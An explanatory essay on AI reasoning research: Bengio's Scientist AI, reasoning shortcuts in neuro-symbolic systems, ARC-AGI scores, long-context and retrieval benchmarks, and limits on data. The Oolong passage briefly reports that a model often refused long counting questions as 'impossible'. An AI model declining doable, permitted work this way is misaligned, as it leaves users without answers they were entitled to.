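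Critics also worry that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, since companies are already building powerful systems by other methods. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design is close enough to current systems that it need not take a decade. As a stopgap that could be useful much sooner, he and his colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing model to work out what might go wrong with a request, so that it can block dangerous requests. But that model would not have learned from tagged data from the beginning, so there would be much less reason to trust its estimates of what is true.

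The objection most relevant to using all available data is that a system that only reads will learn less than one that can try things. Recorded observations can't always settle what causes what, as the supplement records showed. Bengio accepts this, noting in *AI Scientists* that even an infinite dataset will usually fit many causal theories. LeWAM has an advantage here within its narrow field, because its recordings include robots' actions and what followed them.

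Bengio replies that the data include the results of past experiments, and that the system could help people choose the next one. A trial could decide between the two theories about the supplement, whereas additional ordinary records could not. If doctors give the supplement to 100 randomly chosen patients, the theory that favours the supplement predicts that about 78 will be stable, and the other predicts about 60. If 61 turned out to be stable, the odds would change from 2 to 1 in favour of the supplement to about 750 to 1 against it.

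Someone would still have to run the trial and wait a year for the results. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can check an idea almost for free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A machine that ran its own trials would have to wait just as long for patients to respond, so in medicine, leaving the experiments to people may be only a small disadvantage of Bengio's system. The objection to leaving them to people is much stronger in software or robotics, where a machine can try thousands of actions in a day.

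## Experiments on whether perception and reasoning fit together

A system that joins a neural network to a reasoner works as intended only if the network's symbols mean what the people who wrote the rules intended. For example, when a network that reads tumour scans outputs "growth", the tumour should have grown. Researchers call this link between a symbol and its intended meaning *symbol grounding*. Engineers mostly judge a system by its final answers, but it can get nearly all of them right even when its symbols are badly grounded.

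### Right answers from wrong symbols

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system gives right answers while its symbols mean something other than intended. Its example is a self-driving car with one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network processes the camera image and outputs two symbols, "pedestrian" and "red light", each true or false. In training, the system receives only the correct action for each image, stop or go. Suppose the network learns to mark "red light" as true whenever there is a pedestrian. The car still stops, so training never corrects the error.

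The error becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network with other rules. An ambulance on an emergency call may cross a red light if nobody is in the road. If its network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance drives on. The cancer assistant could fail in the same way. Tumour growth and severe side effects are both reasons to change drugs, so a network trained only on doctors' decisions could confuse the two, and a later rule that treated them differently would then give bad advice. The risk is especially high for a system meant to use all available data, because people will ask it questions that nobody anticipated during its training.

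A street scene can contain only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither. The network must report the empty scene correctly, because that is the only one in which the car may go. It can report each of the other three as any of those three, since they all make the car stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign symbols to scenes, of which only one is correct. All 27 produce the right action, so training on any number of extra scenes labelled "stop" or "go" would not favour the correct one.

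Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case. A network reads three handwritten digits, and the only training signal is a rule that the first two must add up to the third. The network can satisfy the rule by calling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

Whether correct answers are enough to teach a network what each symbol means depends on the rule and on the training examples. Suppose a network learns to add digits from two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. Marconato and colleagues show that two more examples rule this out. If two 5s have the sum 10, the network must read the 5 correctly, and therefore the 4. If a 5 and a 3 have the sum 8, it must also read the 3 correctly, and therefore the 2. DeepProbLog could learn digits from sums alone for a similar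 reason. It used the same network for every image, and when both images show the same digit, the sum is twice that digit.

With other rules, no number of examples is enough to rule out shortcuts. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), shortcuts come from symmetries in the rules. Sudoku has such a symmetry because a valid grid stays valid when every 1 is swapped with every 2.

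Networks often take these shortcuts. For *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Stefano Teso and two colleagues trained three kinds of system to add two digits shown in images, with every pair of digits in the training data. Depending on the kind, 83% to 100% of the systems that fitted the sums almost perfectly had taken a shortcut. In these systems one network processed both images at once, so it could, for example, report the two digits in the wrong order. The shortcuts disappeared when a network processed each image separately.

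They came back when the researchers cut the training data to 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. Because 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 are both 12, a network can swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. On the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms, one system got 99.3 out of 100 for sums and 0.2 for digits. Random guessing would have scored about 10 for digits, so this network had learned a consistent but wrong code for them.

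In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a system handles new combinations. They trained an existing method to add pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, then tested it on pairs with one of each. It read 27% of the digits correctly and got 5% of the sums right. They also trained it to judge whether small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits were valid. It judged 76% of the boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four digits.

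### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), this is the only general method sure to work, but such labels are rarely available. Marconato and colleagues add that, in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of symbols. One dataset of real driving scenes uses 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as "obstacle" and "road clear", which have about two million combinations.

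In the 2023 experiments, a DeepProbLog system trained on these scenes scored 71.4 for its choice of action and 39.4 for its symbols. Adding labels for the symbols raised the symbol score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so an engineer who checked only the actions would have chosen the system with the worse symbols. Some of the labels were poor, particularly those for left turns.

A less demanding method needs only one labelled example of each symbol. The network turns every image into a list of numbers and gives a new image the label of the example whose numbers are closest. Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia tested this method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), using digit pairs like those in the 2023 experiments. With one labelled image per digit, one system's accuracy on digits rose from 13% to 95%. Galván-López and colleagues combined the method with a search through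 valid solutions. Their system read 99% of the Sudoku digits correctly, judged 90% of the boards correctly, and got 93% of the sums right on the mixed pairs.

Real driving scenes were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 of them, and the F1 score for symbols only rose from 8 to 16 out of 100. (Their baseline was far below the 2023 one, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.) The method assumes that images of the same thing end up close together. This suits handwritten 7s, which mostly look alike, but two scenes with a clear road may have little else in common.

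Another remedy is to train the same network on a second task that breaks the symmetry. DeepProbLog's F1 score for digits was 0 when it trained on a few sums, and 99.8 when it trained on both the sums and the products of the same images. For the car, examples of ambulances crossing red lights but stopping for pedestrians would be enough. Someone has to think of such a task and collect its answers. Adding rules has a similar limitation. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which extra knowledge helped only where it settled a choice that the answers had left open.

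Some remedies need no labels. Processing each object separately would remove all 26 shortcuts in the car example, since a detector that receives only the traffic light cannot respond to pedestrians. But another program must first find the light and the pedestrians in the picture. Engineers can also require the network to redraw each image from its symbols. This rules out a network that calls every digit 0, but not one that consistently swaps 4s and 9s, and it is impractical for busy street scenes. In the 2023 experiments with even and odd pairs, redrawing alone left the scores for digits near zero.

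Even if nobody can remove the shortcuts, it helps to know which symbols they affect. A method called bears trains five to ten networks on the same task and encourages them to find different solutions. Where the networks disagree about a symbol, the answers don't determine its meaning, so people can focus their labelling there. A single network that treats its symbols as independent often can't represent this uncertainty, because it also gives some probability to impossible combinations, as with the two digits written with the same ambiguous stroke.

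Language models that handle images may avoid much of the problem, because they are trained on huge numbers of pictures with captions that name what is in them. Marconato and colleagues think this training probably works like a mixture of symbol labels and many extra tasks. However, they cite tests in which such models failed to recognise basic visual concepts, and a 2025 finding that language models asked to produce symbols and a program to solve a task sometimes invent badly grounded symbols that still lead to right answers. Researchers do not yet know whether the theory of reasoning shortcuts applies to these models. A hospital that used one to convert scans into facts would therefore have to check those facts as well as the treatments based on them.

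### Does good grounding lead to good reasoning?

Even with perfect symbols, a system may fail if it also has to learn to reason with them. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this with pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. Their baseline system produced the whole solution in one step and was trained only on whether that solution was right. Their own system, iLTN, kept a probability for every digit in every cell and revised these probabilities over many steps to fit the rules better. Its training compared the probabilities after each step with the correct solution. Both systems read about 95% of the digits in the training puzzles correctly.

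The test puzzles differed from the training puzzles in one of three ways. When they contained digits absent from training, iLTN solved 31 out of 50 (62%) and the baseline solved 4 (8%). With new arithmetic rules, iLTN scored 52% and the baseline 22%. On hard puzzles that required longer chains of deduction, iLTN scored 36% and the baseline 4%. Shahid and Rothe report overall scores of 51.2% for iLTN and 11.3% for the baseline.

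Neither system could name the new digits, but iLTN could still tell a 7 from an 8, which is enough to apply a rule that the digits in a row must all differ.

Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning has to be trained explicitly and does not emerge from grounding alone. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because the baseline lacked both the step-by-step procedure and the training on each step, and either could explain the gap. A version of iLTN trained only on final solutions would separate their effects. The conclusion also applies only to reasoners that have to learn, since an ordinary Sudoku program, given the right digits, can solve every valid Sudoku without training.

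A third version of the system did worse than the full system, even though it received correct symbols instead of pictures, which should have made its task easier. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.45 for satisfying the rules, compared with 0.76 for the full system, and it solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average. Shahid and Rothe suggest that uncertain input during training taught the full system to reason more robustly. If they are right, engineers who perfect perception and reasoning separately and then connect them may get a worse system than those who train both together. However, the evidence comes from only one set of artificial puzzles, and nobody has yet shown the same effect with photographs or medical records.

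### A separate reasoner on ARC-AGI-2

Unlike Sudoku, where the rules are known in advance, ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can discover the rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct in at most two attempts. People find most of these puzzles easy. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules beforehand.

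*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid system from the company CoreThink. Ordinary code first groups neighbouring coloured cells into objects and records their position, size, colours and holes. A language model then suggests which of 22 basic patterns might explain each pair of grids. The system discards suggestions that don't recur across the examples or that refer to nonexistent objects. It gives the rest as a hint to the language model Grok-4, which produces several answers. A vote among these answers decides each cell of the final grid.

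Grok-4 alone scored 16.0% on the public puzzles, and the hybrid scored 24.4%. To find out where the gain came from, Das and colleagues removed parts of the system:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Hints and voting | 24.4% |
| Hints only | 20.5% |
| Voting only | 17.5% |
| Neither | 15.0% |

The hints added 5.5 percentage points without voting and 6.9 with it, or about seven or eight more of the 120 puzzles in the public set. Das and colleagues caution that the comparison does not fully equalize computation, since the hints take extra computation to produce and give Grok-4 more text to work from.

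They also ran a rival program, ARC Lang Solver, in which a language model writes a rule in plain English, tests it on the examples and revises it. It has no list of patterns or separate code for finding objects, yet it scored 26.6%, slightly better than the hybrid. When another program chose between the two systems' answers, the score rose to 30.8%. The two methods evidently solved partly different puzzles, so the hybrid was useful despite its lower score.

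*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) went further and removed neural networks altogether. Its program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It repeatedly alters its best candidates, using hand-written pattern detectors to suggest promising changes. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles (16 out of 120), using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Combined with NVARC, a neural system that won a 2025 contest, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the contest site Kaggle.

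That leaderboard uses hidden puzzles, so its 31.53% cannot be compared with the 30.8% from the public set. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much AlexNot added. Das and colleagues list NVARC at 27.6%, which suggests a gain of about four points if the puzzles were equally hard.

Newer language models have since scored far higher than all these systems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to results from ARC Prize, the benchmark's organisers, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. GPT-5-Pro, the best language model in the comparison by Das and colleagues, scored 18.3%. The organisers' tests and the public set again contain different puzzles, but the difference is much too large for that to explain. About a year of progress in general models added more than 75 points, compared with the roughly eight points that CoreThink's structure added to one model.

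This is strong evidence that solving such puzzles does not require engineers to build a separate symbolic part. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the model, because a language model can write a rule as a program or an equation while it works, and its reasoning then uses explicit symbols that no engineer designed. The score also does not include the cost of solving each puzzle. AlexNot fails on most of the puzzles, but its result is still impressive for its price.

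### What the gap on ARC-AGI-3 means

Astra scored 100% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. The model was the same, so the difference came from the software around it, which determines how the model receives each screen, how much of the earlier play it can access and how it sends its moves. The score depends on the number of actions, so Astra may have lost some of the points by finishing games inefficiently rather than by failing them.

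The gap shows that a model's abilities can depend heavily on its surroundings, but not that symbolic reasoning was what the model lacked. Better storage of past moves could have the same effect as a better set of rules. Schema is more relevant because it makes a model write explicitly symbolic programs. But it also makes the model test its predictions against past observations and plan with the program, so its large gain with GPT-5.6 Sol could have several causes.

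The benefit has shrunk from 82 points for Schema with GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.7 for the adapted setup with Astra. This is partly because Astra already scored 70.3% with the standard setup, so it could gain at most 29.7 points. The two setups also differ. Still, Astra with the standard setup did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did by itself, so Astra now seems to do some of what Schema did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

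### Is a separate symbolic part needed?

The argument dates back to at least 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn claimed that neural networks could not explain why people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus developed a similar criticism in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argued that to reason about any x, a system needs variables and operations that work whatever x is, and that networks trained on examples tend to fail outside the range of those examples. The digit reader that got 5% of new sums right fits this criticism because its symbols did not generalise, even though its explicit rule for addition generalised perfectly.

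Better support comes from experiments that test systems on longer problems than those they were trained on. Marra and colleagues cite a system trained jointly on perception and symbolic reasoning to choose moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-stacking puzzle. After training with a few disks, it handled more disks better than purely neural systems did. Marcus has also argued that language models that write and run code are already neurosymbolic, and that their success therefore supports the case for symbols. But hardly anyone objects to giving a language model a calculator, so that definition removes much of the disagreement.

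The opposing view is that, with general training, models gradually learn to do the work of whatever engineers build around them. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods using more computation had eventually done better. The ARC-AGI-2 scores follow this pattern closely. But Sutton named two general methods, learning and search, and a solver is a search program. So his argument is stronger against CoreThink's 22 hand-chosen patterns than against Lean or a scheduling program.

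Marra and colleagues, writing after a workshop held by the French research agency CNRS in October 2026, see more promise in efficiency, guarantees and explanations than in top scores, which they mostly leave aside. They expect academic researchers to have difficulty competing with companies that have far more data and computing power. Explicit rules could let a smaller model learn from fewer examples. A separate layer can block a forbidden action every time, whereas a penalty in training only discourages it. A person can also follow an explicit chain of rules to see how the symbols led to a decision.

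AlexNot uses very few resources, which supports the point about efficiency, at least for the puzzles it can solve. The other two benefits depend on grounding. A program could prove that a car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would not cover a child whom the network labels "red light". Even if the car stopped, its explanation would be wrong, because it would give a red light as the reason. A hospital that wants guarantees would need both the separate layer and labelled examples to test the symbols that layer receives.

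A comparison at equal compute could settle the narrower dispute about performance. Three systems would use the same language model on new puzzles, with the same compute per puzzle, including the compute needed to produce and check hints. The first would use all of it for longer reasoning or more attempts by the model alone. The second would hand part of the work to a separate symbolic solver. The third would go through the same stages as the second, but the language model would do the solver's job in words. If the second beat the first but only matched the third, the improvement would come from the stages rather than the symbolic solver.

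The experimenters would need to repeat this at several budgets, with longer chains of reasoning, and with each new generation of models. They should also run every system a second time with correct symbols supplied by hand, so that errors in perception don't obscure the result. None of the ARC-AGI comparisons so far meets all these conditions. If Marcus is right, the solver's advantage should persist, and grow as the problems move further from the training data. If models instead learn to do the solver's reasoning through general training, the advantage should shrink with each generation until the solver is no longer worth its share of the budget.

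## Measurements of how much data one system can reason over

Getting data to the reasoner is a problem for a hospital, but experiments on Sudoku or ARC puzzles can ignore it because each puzzle fits on one screen. Engineers have four ways to bring a large body of data to a reasoner, and each loses something.

### Four routes

One way is to train a network on the data, so that it stores what it learns in its adjustable numbers, or *weights*. This way takes in by far the most data. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion *tokens*, the words and parts of words that language models process. But a network can't store all of that text. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which is 3.6 trillion bits for a network with a trillion weights. Qwen3's training text comes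 to 144 trillion bits, at a rough 4 bits per token after good compression. Networks mostly keep what many documents repeat, and the note about the patient's kidneys exists only once. The weights also don't reliably record which document a fact came from, and they contain nothing newer than the training data. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the limit for that model.

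The user can instead put the data into the model's input. This preserves the exact words, with the date and author of every note, but only for as much text as fits in the *context window*, the amount of material a model can take in at one time. The model also needs the text again for each new question.

*Retrieval* means searching a larger store and passing only selected items to the model. A typical program cuts documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each passage and the question into lists of numbers. It then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The store can be enormous, but a passage the search misses can't affect the answer.

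Finally, people or programs can convert the data into database entries such as "patient 4127, allergic to, penicillin". A *knowledge graph* is a collection of such entries. A rule engine can derive new entries from it by applying its rules to every entry, however many there are. But as with DeepProbLog's symbols, the conversion loses any information for which nobody defined a type of entry.

### What fits in a context window

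The largest context windows in common use in late 2026 hold about a million tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) lists 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol and 1 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among models whose weights anyone can download, it lists 200,000 to 262,000 for several and a million for GLM 5.2. The current Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, all have windows of a million tokens, according to *Every Claude Model*, an independent guide by ClaudeFast.

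The amount of text in a token varies by model. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words in its newer models, compared with 750,000 in older ones, because the newer models cut text into smaller pieces. *War and Peace*, at about 566,000 words, would fit into a million tokens in the older models but is slightly too long in the newer ones.

Patterson and colleagues counted a median of 58,662 words of notes per emergency patient, which would take up about a tenth of a million-token window. So for many patients a model can now take in all the written notes at once, though scans and other hospitals' records would add to the total. The literature is far too large to fit, since the same window holds about 100 papers of 10,000 tokens each, and three million papers would fill 30,000 windows.

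Long inputs also make a model slower and more expensive to run, because it must go back over the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Belcak and colleagues measured three models on rented graphics chips and found that generating text cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per token with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

### Finding one sentence, and counting everything

The size of a context window limits how much text a user can submit, but doesn't measure how well the model uses that text. In the oldest test of this, a tester hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to find it. Leading models now do this almost perfectly. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a standard set of such tasks, as largely saturated for these models.

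But in many of these tests the question and the needle share words, so the model only has to match them. NoLiMa, a 2025 test, removes the shared words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and use that fact to connect the question to the needle, among thousands of other sentences in its input. This is a small version of the relevance problem, since a doctor's question about cancer drugs also shares no words with an old note about creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function.

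In the original experiments, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Small models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B dropped from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, it dropped only from 85.2% to 75.4% over the same lengths. Because these models are old or small, the scores are better evidence of what makes long texts difficult than of how much difficulty the best current models still have.

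*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a newer test that extends the NoLiMa texts to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentences it used. In some versions, a second needle contradicts common knowledge, as it would if it said the opera house was in Hamburg. A model that answers from what it learned in training instead of from the text then gets the question wrong. The cancer assistant would need to pass this kind of test, because a patient's record sometimes differs from what is true of most patients.

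Many real questions depend on all the data rather than on one passage. If a manager asks whether complaints about a ward became more common after March, the answer depends on every complaint. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on questions like this. One half of the test strings together short texts, such as phone messages that are spam or genuine, each with a date and a user number. The system must work out, for example, which type is most common, or how the mix changed after a certain date. Judging a single message is easy, and Bertsch and colleagues removed those that two weaker models both got wrong. A numerical answer earns 0.75 of a point if it is off by one and 0.24 if it is off by five.

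On the half of the test that uses messages, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 out of 100 with 8,000 tokens and 62.4 with 128,000. GPT-5's score fell from 85.6 to 46.4. The other half uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show, whose fans have counted every dice roll and spell by hand. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7 on questions about one episode and 54.1 on questions about three.

The models failed mostly at picking out the right messages and keeping count, rather than at judging individual messages. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct type next to every message, four models improved by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models also left some questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room for its reasoning on 45% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them, often responding that the task was impossible. A short program could do the counting without error, so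 part of this weakness should disappear when a model can write and run code.

Newer models still make mistakes on some long texts. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests models on questions about long online discussions, in which people reply to one another out of order. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.0 with the whole discussion in its input, and 66.7 when prompted to reason step by step.

### When every pair matters

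Counting the complaints in a file takes one pass, but finding all the contradictions in a set of papers takes far more work, because some appear only when two papers are compared. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by the number of times one would have to consult a perfect judge who can look at only a few documents at a time. Finding when Ralph Lauren founded his company in a set of N documents takes at most N consultations. Finding every contradiction can take one for each pair of documents, or N(N − 1)/2, which is 4,950 for 100 documents. Finding groups of three passages that together meet some condition can take a number proportional to N³.

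Singhal and colleagues examined 12 established tasks, including OOLONG, and found that the work in each grows only in proportion to N. They added ten tasks in which it grows faster. In one, the model must find three pairs of contradictory claims hidden among claims from medical abstracts. In another, it must put the shuffled sentences of a book passage back in order. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each task. As the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on the established tasks and from 0.85 to 0.51 on the new ones.

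They also tested a popular way to reduce computation. In a standard language model, a mechanism called *attention* lets the processing of each token draw on every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The method they tested processes each document separately and lets only the question and the answer draw on all of them. Accuracy barely fell on the 12 established tasks, but scores on the new tasks were on average 27% lower, even at 2,000 tokens.

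A larger model would probably score higher on all 22 tasks, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, whatever the model. Size alone had not solved problems about pairs by 2025, when GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on a version of OOLONG that tested them with only 32,000 tokens of text.

### Reading selectively

That score comes from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), which also presents a way to raise it. In this design, a programming environment stores the long text outside the model's input, and the model initially receives only a few facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model then writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces, and the code can call a language model on any piece. For example, the model could write code that uses a second model to check whether each of 10,000 letters mentions missed tablets,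 stores the answers, and counts them. If a piece is too long for the second model, that model can divide it and call further models in the same way, which is why the design is called *recursive*.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces. The first test consists of questions about 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens.

| Method | 1,000 documents | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG pairs (32,000 tokens) |
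|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading everything | 0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with keyword search | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

An ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the recursive systems on the 1,000 documents, so the benefit there came from keeping the text outside the model rather than from recursion. Recursion made a large difference only on the pairs test, which asks for pairs of users who have each posted certain kinds of message. Even there the system avoided most of the work, because a model can label every message once and code can then form the pairs. This method would not find contradictions in the literature unless someone knew which claims to extract, because nobody can label a paper in advance as contradicting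 another one. The pairs test also has only 20 questions.

On the 1,000 documents, the one-level system cost an average of 99 cents per question, while having GPT-5-mini read everything would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. The system was cheaper because it didn't read everything, but its search terms often came from the model's prior knowledge, so it could miss a document that used unexpected words.

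The design also depends on how well the model writes code. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, recursion raised the pairs score only to 23.1, and extra levels didn't help, partly because errors in its code spread to the models it called. Training can reduce the need for a large model. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a small model that divides a document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On OOLONG, the small model did worse on short texts than GPT-5.4 reading each document at once, but equally well above 40,000 tokens.

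Belcak and colleagues question whether models need long context windows at all. They put long documents in files, gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol standard commands for searching and reading parts of a file, and had the models replace their working history with a short summary whenever it grew too long. Across seven sets of tests, Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40.0 points higher with this method than when given the full text, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored between 1.0 and 30.9 points higher. The estimated cost was 4 to 233 times lower. Some of the improvement may come from the commands, which can count and sort as well as search.

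The amount the models read hardly grew with document length, which suggests that most of the questions needed only a small part of the text. None of the tests required comparing all pairs. A summary also loses details for good. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a model that watches a long series of coin tosses and, after summarising them, may be unable to report the result of the 40th. Keeping the full record in a file solves that problem, provided the model checks it.

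Searching a text can give worse results than reading all of it. On the *Dungeons & Dragons* transcripts, GPT-5 with a keyword search and up to five steps scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 reading the transcripts directly. The answers depended on dozens of details spread through hours of conversation, and the search missed too many of them. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that a few selected passages gave better answers than the full text on a set of tests called LOFT. But when the right passage was present, wrong passages from a search engine did more harm than wrong passages chosen at random, and the gap grew with the number of passages. A search engine returns these wrong passages because they resemble what the question asks for. For example, a search of a patient's hospital records for kidney disease might return a letter about the kidney disease of the patient's sister.

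Newer retrieval tests are much closer to an institution's real records. *LongHarness* (2026) uses one with 133 questions about 697 US Treasury documents. These total about 100 million tokens, enough to fill 100 of the largest context windows, and the system has to work out which documents matter. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) simulates the internal records of a technology company, where chat messages and emails outnumber carefully edited pages by more than ten to one. Some of its questions concern documents that contradict each other. Others have no answer in the records, and the system passes only if it recognises this. These unanswerable questions come close to the test that the "use" reading requires, which is to delete the kidney note and check whether the answer changes.

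### How many facts a rule engine can handle

Rule engines reached very large scales long before language models did. Suppose a database contains the entries "amoxicillin is a penicillin" and "penicillins are antibiotics". A rule engine can add "amoxicillin is an antibiotic", then use the new entry in further rules, and continue until no rule produces anything new. In *OWL Reasoning with WebPIE* (2010), Urbani and colleagues did this for 100 billion artificial facts about universities, each stored as a triple of the form "thing, relation, thing". The medical tool from the University at Buffalo has 66 million facts, less than a thousandth as many.

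The number of facts in a problem is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a solver. Solvers can handle some practical problems with millions of variables, but a much smaller problem can be far harder if it has less structure. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a question about colouring the whole numbers up to 7,825 in two colours. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

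Extracting 100 claims from each of three million papers would produce 300 million entries, which a rule engine could easily handle. The main problem would be extraction errors. If 95% of the entries were correct, 15 million would be wrong. Assuming the errors were independent, a conclusion that depended on five entries would have all five correct only 77% of the time, even if the engine made no mistakes. The entries would also omit most of each paper's account of its methods, which careful readers often use to decide between two conflicting papers.

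### How much data there is

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the first version of *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), they expected AI companies to use up high-quality public text before 2026. They revised this in 2024 because filtered web pages had proved to be better training material than they had assumed, and because a network can usefully train on the same text several times. They now estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a likely range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected companies to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

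The 300 trillion tokens of public text would fill 300 million of the largest context windows. Qwen3 was trained on about an eighth of that amount. Training is therefore the only way one system has taken in a sizeable share of all public text, but it also preserves the least detail.

Text is a small part of what machines record. YouTube has said that people upload about 500 hours of video every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. At about 300 tokens per second, a rate Google has used for its Gemini models, a year of uploads comes to roughly 280 trillion tokens, about as much as all public text. Scientific instruments produce even more. The detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider generate about a petabyte of data per second, which is too much to store, so filters discard nearly all of it within moments, before any reasoning system could examine it.

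Private records are harder to count. If 100 million people had charts as long as the median one in the study by Patterson and colleagues, their notes alone would contain nearly 6 trillion words. Emails and chat messages must contain far more. Companies keep most of their working knowledge in such messages, as the simulated records in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* reflect.

### Data that are closed, and data that are wrong

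Website owners are restricting automated collection of some public text. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues checked the sources of C4, a large collection of web pages often used in training. Within about a year, owners had fully restricted the sources of 5% of its tokens. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. These restrictions are requests to automated programs and don't block access by themselves.

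Copyright law can stop an AI from using all available data. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle the case. For scientific papers, the obstacle is often the publisher's contract. A university may subscribe to a journal and still have no right to run a program over the whole archive.

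Privacy law restricts medical records more tightly. A hospital can avoid sending them to an AI company by running an open model on its own machines. Belcak and colleagues tested five such models on a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. All five ran, but several took about twice as long per token when the input was long. A hospital that runs its own model can still use only its own records, though. Finding out how other patients with the same rare mutation responded would require many hospitals to cooperate, each with its own legal duties.

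Secrecy can bias the available data as well as make it incomplete. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator to the versions that appeared in journals. They found that 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. A system that read every journal and reasoned perfectly would still have overestimated the drugs' effectiveness unless it accounted for how companies choose what to publish.

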